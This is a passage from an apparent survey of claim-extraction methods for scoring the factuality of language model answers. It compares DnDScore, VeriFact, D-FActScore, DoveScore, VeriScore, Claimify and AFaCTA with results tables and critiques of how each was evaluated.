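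2. The model rewrites the claim, taking the detail from the answer. "He is best known for hosting CBS News Sunday Morning" becomes a claim about "Charles Osgood, the commentator", which rules out a psychologist of the same name.

To measure the harm from adding too much context, Gunjal and Durrett rewrote claims from Factcheck-Bench with SAFE's prompt and with a simpler prompt of their own. They picked out rewritten claims that now included a second claim. For each one, they had a model write an article supporting everything in the answer except the added claim. Many of these articles supported the original claim but not the rewritten one. After checking by hand which additions were unnecessary, they estimated that the problem affected 1.7% of claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simpler one. In a biography with 40 claims, that is about one and four claims, respectively. The added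 claim does harm only when it is false or unsupported, so the effect on a typical score should be smaller.

They then tested the opposite danger on 726 human-checked claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for a supported claim, was based on a document about the right person. The last column shows how many of the 25 rewrites read by hand were neither ambiguous nor overloaded.

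| Claims given to the verifier | Average words | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, supported | Accuracy, unsupported | Good rewrites of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, not rewritten | 7.6 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | n/a |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 4 |
| SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 6 |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 13 |

Any rewriting is better than none, but the evidence for choosing the molecular method over the simple prompt is weak. The simple prompt was more accurate overall. Judging by the percentages, only 116 of the claims were unsupported, so the molecular method's lead on those is six claims. Its clearest advantage, in the quality of the rewrites, comes from a sample of 25. Even with molecular claims, the verifier accepted more than 60% of the unsupported ones.

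All methods did worst where a biography switches from one person to a namesake. A version given the correct list of namesakes from Wikipedia did much better there, which suggests that the model doesn't know enough about who shares a name.

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that this method may introduce errors because it forces the model to resolve every ambiguity and relies on the model's memory instead of the text. The objection is fair for the first stage, since a model with no information about the second Ann Jansson will not flag the name as ambiguous. The second stage is safer because the prompt calls for details from the answer, but the model may still use details from elsewhere.

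A model that rewrites claims can also hide errors by correcting them. If it changes the date of Curie's chemistry prize from 1912 to 1911, the answer's only error disappears and its score rises from 5 of 6 to 6 of 6. The extraction prompt in *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for medical fact-checking, therefore forbids correcting claims that look wrong. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) goes further and copies claims word for word, which prevents silent corrections but presumably leaves many pronouns in place.

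A compromise is to let the rewriter use only the question and the answer. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* prompts the model to complete a name only if the full form appears in one of these, and to drop a sentence that still has several reasonable readings. Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify also drops sentences it can't disambiguate. This avoids inventing context, but it is also a form of selection, because fewer statements are checked when a model writes vaguely.

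### DnDScore: judging a claim together with its context

Splitting removes information from a claim and rewriting puts some of it back, so the two steps can undo each other. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) compares both orders. If the extractor splits first and then adds context, "He was a director" may become "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". It is then unclear which part the verifier should check, and neighbouring claims start to repeat the same information. If the extractor adds context first, splitting removes some of it and turns the rest into extra claims. "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" then appears once for every sentence about him, and each copy counts towards the score.

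Their alternative starts with *DnD*, a single prompt that produces each claim in a short version and a standalone version. *DnDScore* then gives the verifier both versions and the source document, but asks for a verdict only on the short version, with the standalone version as context. For example, one biography gave the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera the real name of a different wrestler. The standalone claim that he "began his wrestling career" under that name failed, but the short claim correctly passed when checked with the same context.

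Wanner and colleagues ran the combinations on the biographies by twelve language models that they had used in their earlier study of splitting methods:

| Extraction | Short claim alone | Standalone claim alone | Short claim with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, then add context | 33.0% | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Add context, then split | 44.6% | n/a | 61.5% |
| Both at once (DnD) | 35.9% | 47.7% | 51.6% |

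The same biographies thus score anywhere from 33.0% to 61.5%, a much wider range than the 11 points between splitting methods. For DnD's claims, adding context changed 17% of the verdicts, almost always from unsupported to supported. Many of these changes are surely corrections, since a claim about "she" is hard to match with any document. But Wanner and colleagues support the new verdicts mainly with examples like the wrestler's, so the higher scores alone don't show that the verdicts are more accurate. Their verifier was also a small Llama model, and a stronger one might depend less on how the claim is presented.

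DnD's standalone claims are not always faithful to the source text. When Metropolitansky and Larson compared extractors, they found that the source text did not entail 10.9% of DnD's claims, about three times the share for SAFE.

TriQua keeps the context but scores it separately. It stores a claim as a core statement, such as "France has a population of 64.5 million", with a list of qualifiers for time, place or condition. The verifier checks the core and its qualifiers together and marks the wrong parts. Each part counts as one unit, so a wrong year in the France example now gives 3 of 4 instead of 1 of 2. On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, TriQua's scores were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points. The average error was 9.2 points when Liu and colleagues scored the same claims whole, and 9.0 for VeriScore, which keeps qualifiers inside the claim. The gain is small but held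 for all five models they tried. They also noticed that VeriScore sometimes adds context that isn't in the text. TriQua's format suits biographies and may work less well for arguments or explanations.

### VeriFact: finding incomplete and missing claims

Most of this work concerns names, but missing conditions, dates and sources may be a larger part of the problem. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four annotators read 451 claims that SAFE's extractor had taken from answers to real user questions. The annotators judged 12.7% of the claims incomplete. Of those, 38% had an ambiguous term, 6% lacked one side of a comparison, and 51% had lost a condition, a date or a source. In one case, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out that this would happen only if demand for gold jewellery disappeared.

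The annotators also looked for *missing claims*, which Liu and colleagues define as relations of time or cause that no extracted claim captures. They found an average of 1.24 per answer. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, so if the extractor drops "because", the sentence gets a perfect score even though the causal link is false.

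VeriFact adds a repair stage to SAFE's extractor:

1. SAFE's method splits the answer and rewrites the claims.
2. Three language models look for incomplete claims, and a flag from any one of them is enough. To find missing claims, a program marks stretches of the answer that match no extracted claim, and the models decide whether each expresses a relation of time or cause.
3. A model adds the missing context to incomplete claims and writes a new claim for each missing relation.
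4. The verifier checks the repaired list against Google results.

The threshold for flagging is deliberately low because a false alarm does little harm if the rewritten claim is still correct. Individual models agreed poorly with the annotators, but together the three caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing ones.

Liu and colleagues compared extractors on answers they had picked because SAFE did badly on them, so the rates are much higher than in the annotation study. The last column shows the share of the human annotators' claims that the extracted list covers.

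| Extractor | Incomplete claims | Missing claims per answer | Human claims covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 41.7% | 1.46 | 72.5% |
| VERIFY | 43.4% | 0.51 | 78.7% |
| VeriFact | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |

VeriFact roughly halves the share of incomplete claims compared with the best rival. VERIFY misses fewer relations because it extracts fewer, longer claims. GPT-4o judged the results and was also one of VeriFact's three detectors, which could have favoured the method, but a version without GPT-4o still had only 26.3% incomplete claims. A more serious problem is that the rival extractors ran on the older GPT-3.5, so some of VeriFact's gain may come from using better models.

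When annotators completed the incomplete claims by hand, 24.9% of the repaired claims received a different verdict, mostly away from "supported". If that rate also held in the annotation study, where 12.7% of claims were incomplete, about 3 claims in 100 would change. In the DnDScore experiment, adding context had instead moved verdicts toward "supported". The results probably differ because claims from biographies mostly lack names, which a verifier needs to find support, while the claims repaired by hand more often lacked conditions and sources, which give the verifier more to contradict once they are added. An evaluator therefore can't correct a factuality score for missing context by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

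Newer extraction prompts are designed to prevent these losses. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), an evaluation of AI research agents, splits only independent, parallel statements and never separates a condition or qualifier from its main clause. MedSNIP splits a list of side effects into one claim each, but keeps a chain of causes in a clinical case as a single claim. The pipeline in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) instead restores omitted relations of time, cause and comparison after splitting.

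### True claims that add up to a false text

A text can be false even when every claim extracted from it is complete and true. Chiang and Lee give the example of a Llama model's biography of Dick Hanley, which says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The model combined the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% even though it describes a man who never existed.

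Their measure, *D-FActScore*, sorts the claims into groups before checking them. Two claims belong together if a reader with no other knowledge would take them to be about the same person. The evaluator matches each group with the Wikipedia page that fits it best and checks the whole group against that page alone. For an answer *y* with claims *A<sub>y</sub>* in groups *A<sub>y,i</sub>*, each matched with a page *C<sub>i</sub>*,

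$$D(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_i \left(\text{number of claims in } A_{y,i} \text{ that } C_i \text{ supports}\right)$$

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, and had models write a biography for each name from five retrieved passages. Gunjal and Durrett later took their 726 test claims from this dataset. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

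| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. According to Chiang and Lee, Llama copied the retrieved sentences more faithfully but was worse at keeping namesakes apart. An automatic version of the measure gave scores up to 8 points higher than the annotators' but ranked the three models in the same order. We can infer little about current systems from the size of the gap, because these models are old and the names were chosen to cause confusion. The reversal is still evidence that errors of this kind don't cancel out when an evaluator compares models.

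Getting the order of events wrong can mislead readers as much as confusing who was involved. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, describe a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the outing is placed first, it seems to have provoked the violence. Their benchmark, *MontageLie*, contains 1,303 such cases, built from television transcripts and books that come with human-written summaries. GPT-4o-mini breaks a summary into events, a program shuffles them, and the model writes a new summary one event at a time, presenting each as following the last. The benchmark has four difficulty levels, set by the share of event pairs in the wrong order, which ranges from 80–90% at the easiest level to 5–15% at the hardest.

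An evaluator should score the true summary higher than the shuffled one. Zheng and colleagues measure this with AUC, the chance that it does so for a randomly chosen pair, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%, so it could not tell the two apart. GPT-4o-mini, judging the summary as a whole, reached 64.2%, the best result among existing methods.

Their own method, *DoveScore*, separates claims about events from descriptive claims whose order doesn't matter. It checks both kinds, then compares the order of the correct events in the summary with their order in the source:

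$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_O + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

Here *S<sub>E</sub>* and *S<sub>D</sub>* are the supported shares of event claims and descriptive claims, α is the share of claims about events, and *S<sub>O</sub>* is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If a summary has eight event claims and two descriptive ones, all true, but 40% of the event pairs are in the wrong order, it scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 68%. Its factual precision would be 100%. On MontageLie, DoveScore reached 65.3%, well above FActScore but only one point above GPT-4o-mini's judgement of the whole text. Zheng and colleagues tested no model larger than Llama 70B, so current models may do considerably better.

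VeriFact's search for missing relations would probably not catch these summaries. The search depends on text that the extractor left out, but the shuffled summaries mostly avoid words like "afterwards", and the false implication comes only from the order.

A claim-by-claim score of 100% means only that every extracted claim passed when checked on its own. If the text is a list of facts about one clearly identified subject, this nearly means that the text is true. In a history, a diagnosis or an explanation, much of the content lies in how the statements connect, so an evaluator should also extract those connections as claims or have someone judge the text as a whole.

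## Using a language model to keep only verifiable content

A standalone claim can still be impossible to check. Song and colleagues give the example of an answer that explains beetroot to a five-year-old and compares its red pigment to a superhero cape, which no search will confirm.

Microsoft's blog post *Claimify*, about an extraction method of the same name, shows how much of a text can be unverifiable. A simple extraction prompt produced 30 claims from GPT-4o's overview of the challenges facing emerging markets. The last six came from closing advice, such as "Comprehensive strategies should consider food security." If the verifier rejects all six, the overview can score at most 24 of 30, or 80%, even if all its facts are right. A model that gives more advice would then look less truthful.

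Many evaluators therefore have a language model remove opinions, advice and hypotheticals before verification. This makes the factuality score easier to interpret, but the removed text can still do harm. "Take ibuprofen for dengue fever" is dangerous advice because the drug raises the risk of bleeding, yet a strict filter would discard it as an instruction. Where advice matters, evaluators have to score it separately, for instance against medical guidelines. Recording what the filter removed also helps. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of Google's AI-written search summaries, the extraction prompt requires the model to give a brief reason whenever it finds no claims.

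### What counts as verifiable

In *AFaCTA*, a study of claim detection in political speeches, Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) call a statement verifiable if it is specific enough to guide a fact-checker's search. "MIT is one of the best universities according to the QS ranking" clearly qualifies, while "MIT is a good university" is much less verifiable. They also count "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" as verifiable, although it could express either a feeling or a claim about rankings. Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree, and every selector has to set a threshold. They still consider verifiability more objective than check-worthiness, which depends more on the annotator's knowledge and politics.

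Wording alone doesn't reliably show whether a sentence can be verified. "I believe hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" is phrased as an opinion but contains a medical claim that evidence can refute. If a filter dropped every sentence of this form, false statements would go unchecked whenever a model put "I believe" in front of them. Ni and colleagues therefore keep any statement that explicitly presents a verifiable fact, even if the rest is subjective. For example, a governor's statement thanking the legislature for funding a project is kept because the funding can be checked, even though the gratitude can't.

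Attributing a claim to someone can also make it verifiable. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* excludes speculation stated on its own but keeps "X predicts Y", because evidence can show whether X made the prediction. The rule is sensible, but the verdict then covers only what X said, so an answer gets full credit for accurately reporting someone's unfounded medical theory.

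Some hypothetical claims can be checked, so excluding them is less clear-cut than most exclusion lists suggest. For example, "If the Earth had no Moon, its tides would be weaker" can be checked using physics. A filter that drops all hypotheticals will lose some checkable content in scientific and legal answers.

### Classifying whole sentences

The simplest selector keeps or discards one sentence at a time. Factcheck-GPT, the fact-checking system published with *Factcheck-Bench*, labels each sentence as a factual claim, an opinion, not a claim (such as a question or command), or other (such as "As a language model, I cannot..."). It then verifies only the factual claims.

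The researchers asked ChatGPT whether each of 311 sentences contained a factual statement, of which 277 actually did. Its answers were right 81.4% of the time, whereas keeping every sentence would have been right 89.1% of the time. ChatGPT wrongly dropped 46 factual sentences. The published accuracy and precision imply that it dropped 68 in all, so about two thirds of its removals were mistakes. When it applied the four labels to individual claims, it classified more of the real opinions as factual claims than as opinions.

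The model is old, and the researchers deliberately picked answers full of facts, but the same arithmetic applies to better models. If 900 of 1,000 sentences are factual, a selector that wrongly drops only 5% of the factual ones loses 45. It must then remove at least 46 of the other 100 sentences to drop more of those than factual ones. A dense biography may have so few sentences worth removing that filtering isn't worth the loss of factual ones.

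AFaCTA tries to make the decision more reliable by putting the question to the model in three ways:

1. The model answers directly whether the statement contains verifiable information.
2. The model separates the objective from the subjective parts, extracts the factual part, and reasons about whether it can be verified.
3. The model argues both that the statement contains verifiable information and that it doesn't. A further call judges which argument is better, and then judges again with their order reversed, because models tend to favour one position.

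The first two steps count as one vote each, and each of the two judgements in the third counts as half a vote. The statement counts as a factual claim if it gets more than 1.5 of the 3 votes. If the direct answer is no, the second step finds a fact, and the two judgements disagree, the total is 1.5, so the selector drops the statement.

Ni and colleagues tested this on 816 sentences from speeches by US governors. Two experts labelled the sentences independently, then settled their disagreements to produce the correct labels. The table compares GPT-4's accuracy with the experts' average accuracy before they settled their disagreements.

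| Sentences | Share of all | GPT-4 accuracy | Expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 86.3% | 92.8% |
| All three steps agree | 49% | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| Steps disagree | 51% | 74.6% | 90.8% |

Agreement is thus a good sign that the label is right, but only because the steps differ. When the researchers ran the first question eleven times with step-by-step reasoning, the answers were unanimous for 58% of sentences, and only 84.2% of those unanimous answers were correct. The model seems to repeat the same misunderstandings when it is asked the same question again. However, the second and third steps of the vote use about 6.5 and 8.5 times as much text as the first.

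Ni and colleagues designed the method to save annotators' time by having them label only the sentences on which the steps disagree. An automatic factuality evaluation usually has no annotators, so it would have to accept the weaker labels for half the text.

Even if a classifier labels every sentence correctly, unverifiable claims can get through because some sentences mix fact and opinion. For example, a classifier should keep "Marie Curie, a remarkable scientist, was born in Warsaw in 1867", since it contains facts. An extractor that then splits the whole sentence into claims may produce the claim that Curie was remarkable.

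### VeriScore: selecting and extracting in one prompt

Song and colleagues address this with VeriScore, which selects claims while extracting them. Their definition of a verifiable claim has three parts:

- It describes a single event or state, together with any details of time, place or relation needed to identify what it is about. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993" describes an event, and "Westborough is a town in Worcester" a state.
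- Reliable external sources, such as Wikipedia, could confirm or refute it.
- It isn't a personal experience, opinion, hypothetical, suggestion, piece of advice or instruction.

The model extracts claims from the answer one sentence at a time, with only one call per sentence. Each prompt marks the current sentence and includes up to three sentences before it and one after it. For a question-answering task, the prompt also includes the question. The model uses this context to replace pronouns and fill in missing details, then returns either a list of claims or a statement that there are none.

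The number of claims VeriScore extracts varies greatly with the kind of text. From GPT-4's answers, it took an average of 2.08 claims per sentence for biographies, 1.71 for simple explanations and 0.03 for fiction. Song and colleagues see this as evidence that the method recognises unverifiable content. The fiction result is convincing, but the averages don't show whether VeriScore kept the right claims from the other texts.

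The human evaluation of VeriScore dates from April 2024, used GPT-4 and Claude 3 as extractors, and is now mainly of historical interest. Three annotators compared claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE for 120 texts, including web pages, stories and personal anecdotes. They chose the list that covered the verifiable content better and included less unverifiable content. They favoured SAFE in only 26 of 360 choices, and were hesitant in 19 of those. For one text about a student's geometry test, SAFE produced claims such as "I am currently in 9th grade", while VeriScore produced none.

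The result shows that the annotators strongly disliked the needless claims in SAFE's lists. It is weaker evidence that VeriScore extracts every claim it should, because missing claims are harder to notice than needless ones, and the annotators compared the two lists without counting what each had omitted.

Another part of the study shows that claims can pass a filter for verifiability and still be hard to verify. Annotators checked 320 of the extracted claims against Google results and found 55% supported, only 2.8% contradicted, and 42% inconclusive. The researchers then examined 15 of the inconclusive claims more closely. Two were too vague for anyone to check, including one about unnamed archaeologists finding Roman weapons on a hot afternoon. The full web page confirmed another, and further searches on the other 12 produced only one weak contradiction.

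VeriScore still puts contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. Annotators labeled 135 of the 144 claims in that category as inconclusive and 9 as contradicted. Removing opinions therefore solves only part of the problem, because a claim that is verifiable in principle can still count as an error when a search finds nothing conclusive.

The definition also leaves difficult cases. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. The sentence could describe either one state, or a victory and two related states. They call theirs a working definition for this reason.

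### How Claimify works

Metropolitansky and Larson give selection its own stage in Claimify. The input is a question and its answer, which pass through four stages:

1. *Sentence splitting.* A standard program divides the answer into sentences and attaches some of the surrounding text to each. In the published tests, every stage saw the five preceding sentences, and the selection stage also saw the five that followed.
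2. *Selection.* A language model drops a sentence with nothing verifiable in it, keeps a fully verifiable one, or rewrites a mixed one without its unverifiable parts.
3. *Disambiguation.* The model looks for words or grammar with several possible meanings. If the question and context settle the meaning, it writes a clarified sentence. If they don't, it excludes the sentence.
4. *Decomposition.* The model splits each remaining sentence into standalone claims.

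At the selection stage, the model is told to ignore whether a statement is true, relevant or ambiguous. It must also use the context to recognise introductions and conclusions. For example, it should drop "Guests suggest several strategies" if the next sentences name the guests and their strategies, because the sentence then adds no information. If a sentence mixes verifiable and unverifiable content, the model rewrites it to keep only the verifiable part. In a sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it removes "mind blowing" and keeps the number.

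The model makes this decision three times, and the sentence advances only if at least two attempts find verifiable content. Disambiguation follows the same two-out-of-three rule. A sentence that goes through the whole process therefore takes at least seven model calls, compared with one for VeriScore.

Disambiguation depends on whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. For example, "she" is clear if the previous sentence names only one woman, but "next year" is unclear if nothing gives the current year. Grammar can also leave the meaning open, as in "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", where each company may have benefited in one field or both.

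Excluding such sentences can also discard verifiable claims. The overview of emerging markets reported a UN finding that contaminated water had made residents of Derna, Libya, ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". It was unclear whether the UN or the writer had drawn this conclusion. According to Microsoft, Claimify therefore excluded the whole sentence, so nobody would have checked whether the water had made people ill. Such exclusions are uncommon, affecting 3.2% of sentences with GPT-4o and at most 5.4% with any model tested.

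During decomposition, the model puts implied context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A reader can then see which parts came from the surrounding text and treat them with more caution. The prompt also includes an instruction to keep attributions such as "John highlights".

Claimify can still add too much detail. The same overview stated that Afghanistan and Sudan had experienced "similar challenges to those of Libya". Claimify turned this into six claims, including the more specific claim that both countries had experienced challenges related to contaminated water. If Sudan had suffered floods but no contaminated water, the verifier might count an error against the answer that the extractor had introduced.

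### The Curie answer

Applying Claimify's rules to the Curie answer by hand gives the following result.

| Original sentence | Selection and disambiguation | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie, a remarkable scientist, was born in Warsaw in 1867. | Drop "remarkable" | Marie Curie was a scientist. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Marie Curie was born in 1867. |
| She discovered polonium and radium with her husband Pierre. | Replace "she" with "Marie Curie" | Marie Curie discovered polonium with her husband Pierre. Marie Curie discovered radium with her husband Pierre. |
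| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. | Replace "she" with "Marie Curie" | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. |
| She is probably the most inspiring figure in French science. | Drop the sentence | None |

The model should not add Pierre's surname, because the answer doesn't give it and the prompt forbids outside knowledge. It must also not correct the wrong date of the chemistry prize. Six of the seven claims are true, so factual precision is 86%.

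If the extractor had also kept the claims that Curie was remarkable and that she is probably the most inspiring figure in French science, and the verifier had rejected both, the score would have been 6 of 9, or 67%. Selection prevents this drop, but it doesn't prevent padding. The model could reasonably add that Pierre was Curie's husband. It might also trim the last sentence to "Marie Curie is a figure in French science", since several examples in the selection prompt keep a plain fact from a sentence of praise. With both claims added, the score would be 8 of 9, or 89%. Filtering for verifiability doesn't remove them, because both are verifiable.

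### Three tests for an extractor

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other methods on BingCheck, a set of 396 long answers by Microsoft Copilot, formerly Bing Chat. Three annotators marked which of the 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim, with two labelling each sentence after the practice rounds. They found at least one in 63% of the sentences. GPT-4o served as both extractor and judge for all the main results.

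The entailment test uses GPT-4o to judge whether a claim must be true if its source sentence, read in context, is true. The source entailed 99.2% of VeriScore's claims and 99.0% of Claimify's, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Both methods therefore rarely misstate the text, but the test doesn't measure what they leave out.

Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate the purpose of the coverage test with the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." One extractor returns the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes. Another returns the claims that it has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. Both correctly find something factual in the sentence, so a test of whole sentences would score them equally.

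The finer test divides the sentence into three pieces of information, called elements. The two numbers are verifiable, and "iconic" isn't. The extractor with the vague list includes "iconic" and omits both numbers, while the other extractor includes both numbers and leaves out "iconic". An unverifiable element counts as included only if a claim states it explicitly. For example, the claim that a drug tripled survival rates may suggest the power of modern medicine, but that implication shouldn't lower the extractor's score.

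In the table, precision is the share of included elements that are verifiable. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for verifiable and unverifiable elements, so an extractor has to handle both well to score high.

| Extractor | Verifiable elements captured | Unverifiable elements kept | Precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 11.2% | 96.7% | 83.7 |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 3.1% | 98.6% | 62.5 |
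| SAFE | 87.4% | 73.8% | 81.7% | 57.3 |
| DnD | 92.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% | 56.2 |

VeriScore's lists are the cleanest, but they omit almost half of the verifiable content. Nothing in the human preference study suggested this problem. SAFE and DnD include most of the verifiable content, but also most of the content they should have left out.

A rough calculation shows how this could affect a measured error rate. The published figures imply about 27 unverifiable elements for every 100 verifiable ones. Suppose that 10 of the 100 verifiable elements are false, each extracted element becomes one claim, and the verifier rejects everything unverifiable. If each extractor misses true and false elements at the same rate, the measured error rate would be about 27% with SAFE, 13% with Claimify and 11% with VeriScore. VeriScore comes closest to the true 10% despite its omissions. That advantage depends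 on the equal omission rates, and it disappears if the evaluator wants to find every error in a particular answer.

Metropolitansky and Larson also tested the sentence classifiers. AFaCTA kept 94.5% of the sentences with a factual claim and Factcheck-GPT kept 96.1%, but they also kept 40% and 44% of the sentences without one. Claimify kept 93.9% of the sentences with a factual claim and 12% of those without. Part of the gap may come from a lack of context. Factcheck-GPT is given none and AFaCTA only one sentence on either side, so they can't easily identify an introduction or conclusion.

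The context test checks whether missing information changes the verdict. A model expands the claim with all the context in the question and answer. The evaluator then searches for evidence on both versions and compares the verdicts. Unlike the claim about John Smith and regulation, a claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount gets the same verdict without the missing name, because a search can only lead to the US Supreme Court.

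A short claim can get the same verdict as the full claim and still fail the test if the evidence for it doesn't support the full claim. For example, a page about a man who designs buildings may support the claim that "Miller has been described as an architect", but the answer meant the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

The methods differ much less on this test than on coverage. With Google search, 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed, compared with 78.2–78.4% for the others. With Bing, Claimify's lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant. With Google, adding context changed the verdict for roughly one claim in eight under every method. Some of these changes may be search noise, since a longer claim leads to different queries, but none of the methods has solved the problem of missing context.

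### Which stage makes the difference

Metropolitansky and Larson also ran Claimify with parts removed. The last column gives the share of claims that passed the context test with Bing.

| Version of Claimify | Entailed | Element macro-F1 | Context test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.0% | 83.7 | 80.5% |
| No selection | 98.0% | 54.4 | 81.1% |
| Selection drops sentences but doesn't rewrite them | 97.7% | 74.7 | 80.2% |
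| No disambiguation | 98.3% | 75.9 | 80.9% |

Without selection, coverage falls to about the level of SAFE and DnD, even though the decomposition prompt also tells the model to list only verifiable statements. GPT-4o evidently doesn't follow that instruction well while splitting and rewriting. Dropping whole sentences recovers about 20 of the 29 lost points, and rewriting mixed sentences recovers the other 9.

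The effect of disambiguation is more surprising, because it improved coverage but not performance on the context test, which it seems better suited to improve. This may be because the stage also checks for a writer's interpretations presented as somebody else's statements, as in the sentence about the UN, so it may catch unverifiable content that selection missed.

### How far the results can be trusted

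The test favours Claimify in several ways. Claimify's developers designed the measures, and one developer was among the three annotators. When two annotators disagreed, that developer's label or later decision determined the final label. The annotators' guidelines and Claimify's selection prompt also share several examples, including "Technological progress should be inclusive", given in both as a statement with nothing to verify. Claimify therefore had better instructions than the other methods about what the annotators would count as verifiable.

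The coverage test also left out sentences that Claimify had excluded as ambiguous. Counting their content as missed would probably lower Claimify's 87.6% by less than 5 points, so the omission alone doesn't explain its lead over VeriScore. The judging prompts seem fairly sound, since the researchers reviewed 806 coverage labels by hand and disagreed with only 25.

Claimify's advantage over VeriScore depends on the model. When Mistral Large replaced GPT-4o, Claimify's macro-F1 was 74.9 and VeriScore's was 74.8. With DeepSeek-V3, the scores were 76.7 and 76.6. SAFE and DnD stayed between 53 and 56 with both models. VeriScore's poor coverage may be largely due to how GPT-4o responded to the prompt. The evidence for filtering out unverifiable content is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using Claimify's four stages instead of VeriScore's single prompt.

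All of this evidence comes from one set of answers by one chatbot, and other formats may cause different errors. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a list item such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be a recommendation or something a company has done. If the heading of a long list is more than five sentences back, the model can't determine which. Claimify may also keep a statement with no date, such as "The unemployment rate decreased in California", even though no one can check it without knowing the period.

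*Peerify* (2026) later compared other extractors on peer reviews of scientific papers, which mix facts with questions, criticism and recommendations. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached an F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.895 for o4-mini and 0.915 for GPT-5-mini. Most of the difference was in recall, meaning that Qwen3-4B missed more claims. The researchers still chose it for their benchmark, partly because extraction involves so many calls that the stronger models would have cost too much. They removed speculation and rhetorical questions after extraction, but this filtering can't restore the claims that Qwen3-4B missed.

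## Choosing claims by relevance and importance

After a selector removes opinions and advice, evidence can settle the remaining claims, but some matter much more than others. In the Curie answer, "Marie Curie was a scientist" and the date of her chemistry prize are both verifiable, but an error in one would bother most readers far more than in the other. An evaluator can account for this by dropping minor claims or giving them less weight.

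### Relevance, importance and harm

Beyond verifiability, claims can be chosen by relevance, importance or potential for harm, which are easy to confuse. Relevance is whether a claim helps to answer the question. Importance is how much it matters to the reader if the claim is false or missing. Potential for harm is the harm that could result if someone acted on the claim and it was false.

Suppose a parent asks which medicine will lower a child's fever. The answer names paracetamol, gives the maximum number of doses per day, and adds that Americans call the drug acetaminophen. The name of the medicine is the most relevant claim, because the parent asked for it. An error in the dose limit could do the most harm, although the question didn't mention doses. The American name is a minor detail for most parents, but important to one buying the drug in the United States. Relevance is probably easier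 to judge than potential harm or importance to a particular reader, since it takes only the question and the claim, though SAFE's relevance check shows that a model can still misjudge it.

Users seem to treat harmful errors differently from other errors. Participants in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of sustained chatbot use, treated hallucinations as routine problems but put harmful outputs in a separate category. A chatbot had told one participant to sterilise frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. Even if a verifiability filter kept this advice, ordinary factual precision would give it no more weight than a wrong birth year.

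### Check-worthiness in political debates

Fact-checking organisations can't check everything a politician says, so they have to choose which claims to check. According to *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification* (2018), the first system to automate this choice was ClaimBuster, which learned from sentences in US presidential debates. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes the full dataset of 23,533 sentences that candidates spoke between 1960 and 2016. A sentence is check-worthy if it contains a factual claim whose truth the general public would want to know. For example, a claim that the country lost 163,000 jobs in a month is check-worthy, while "I was Governor of Georgia for four years" is factual but unimportant. Annotators labelled 24% of the sentences check-worthy and 10% factual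 but unimportant, and found no factual claim in the rest.

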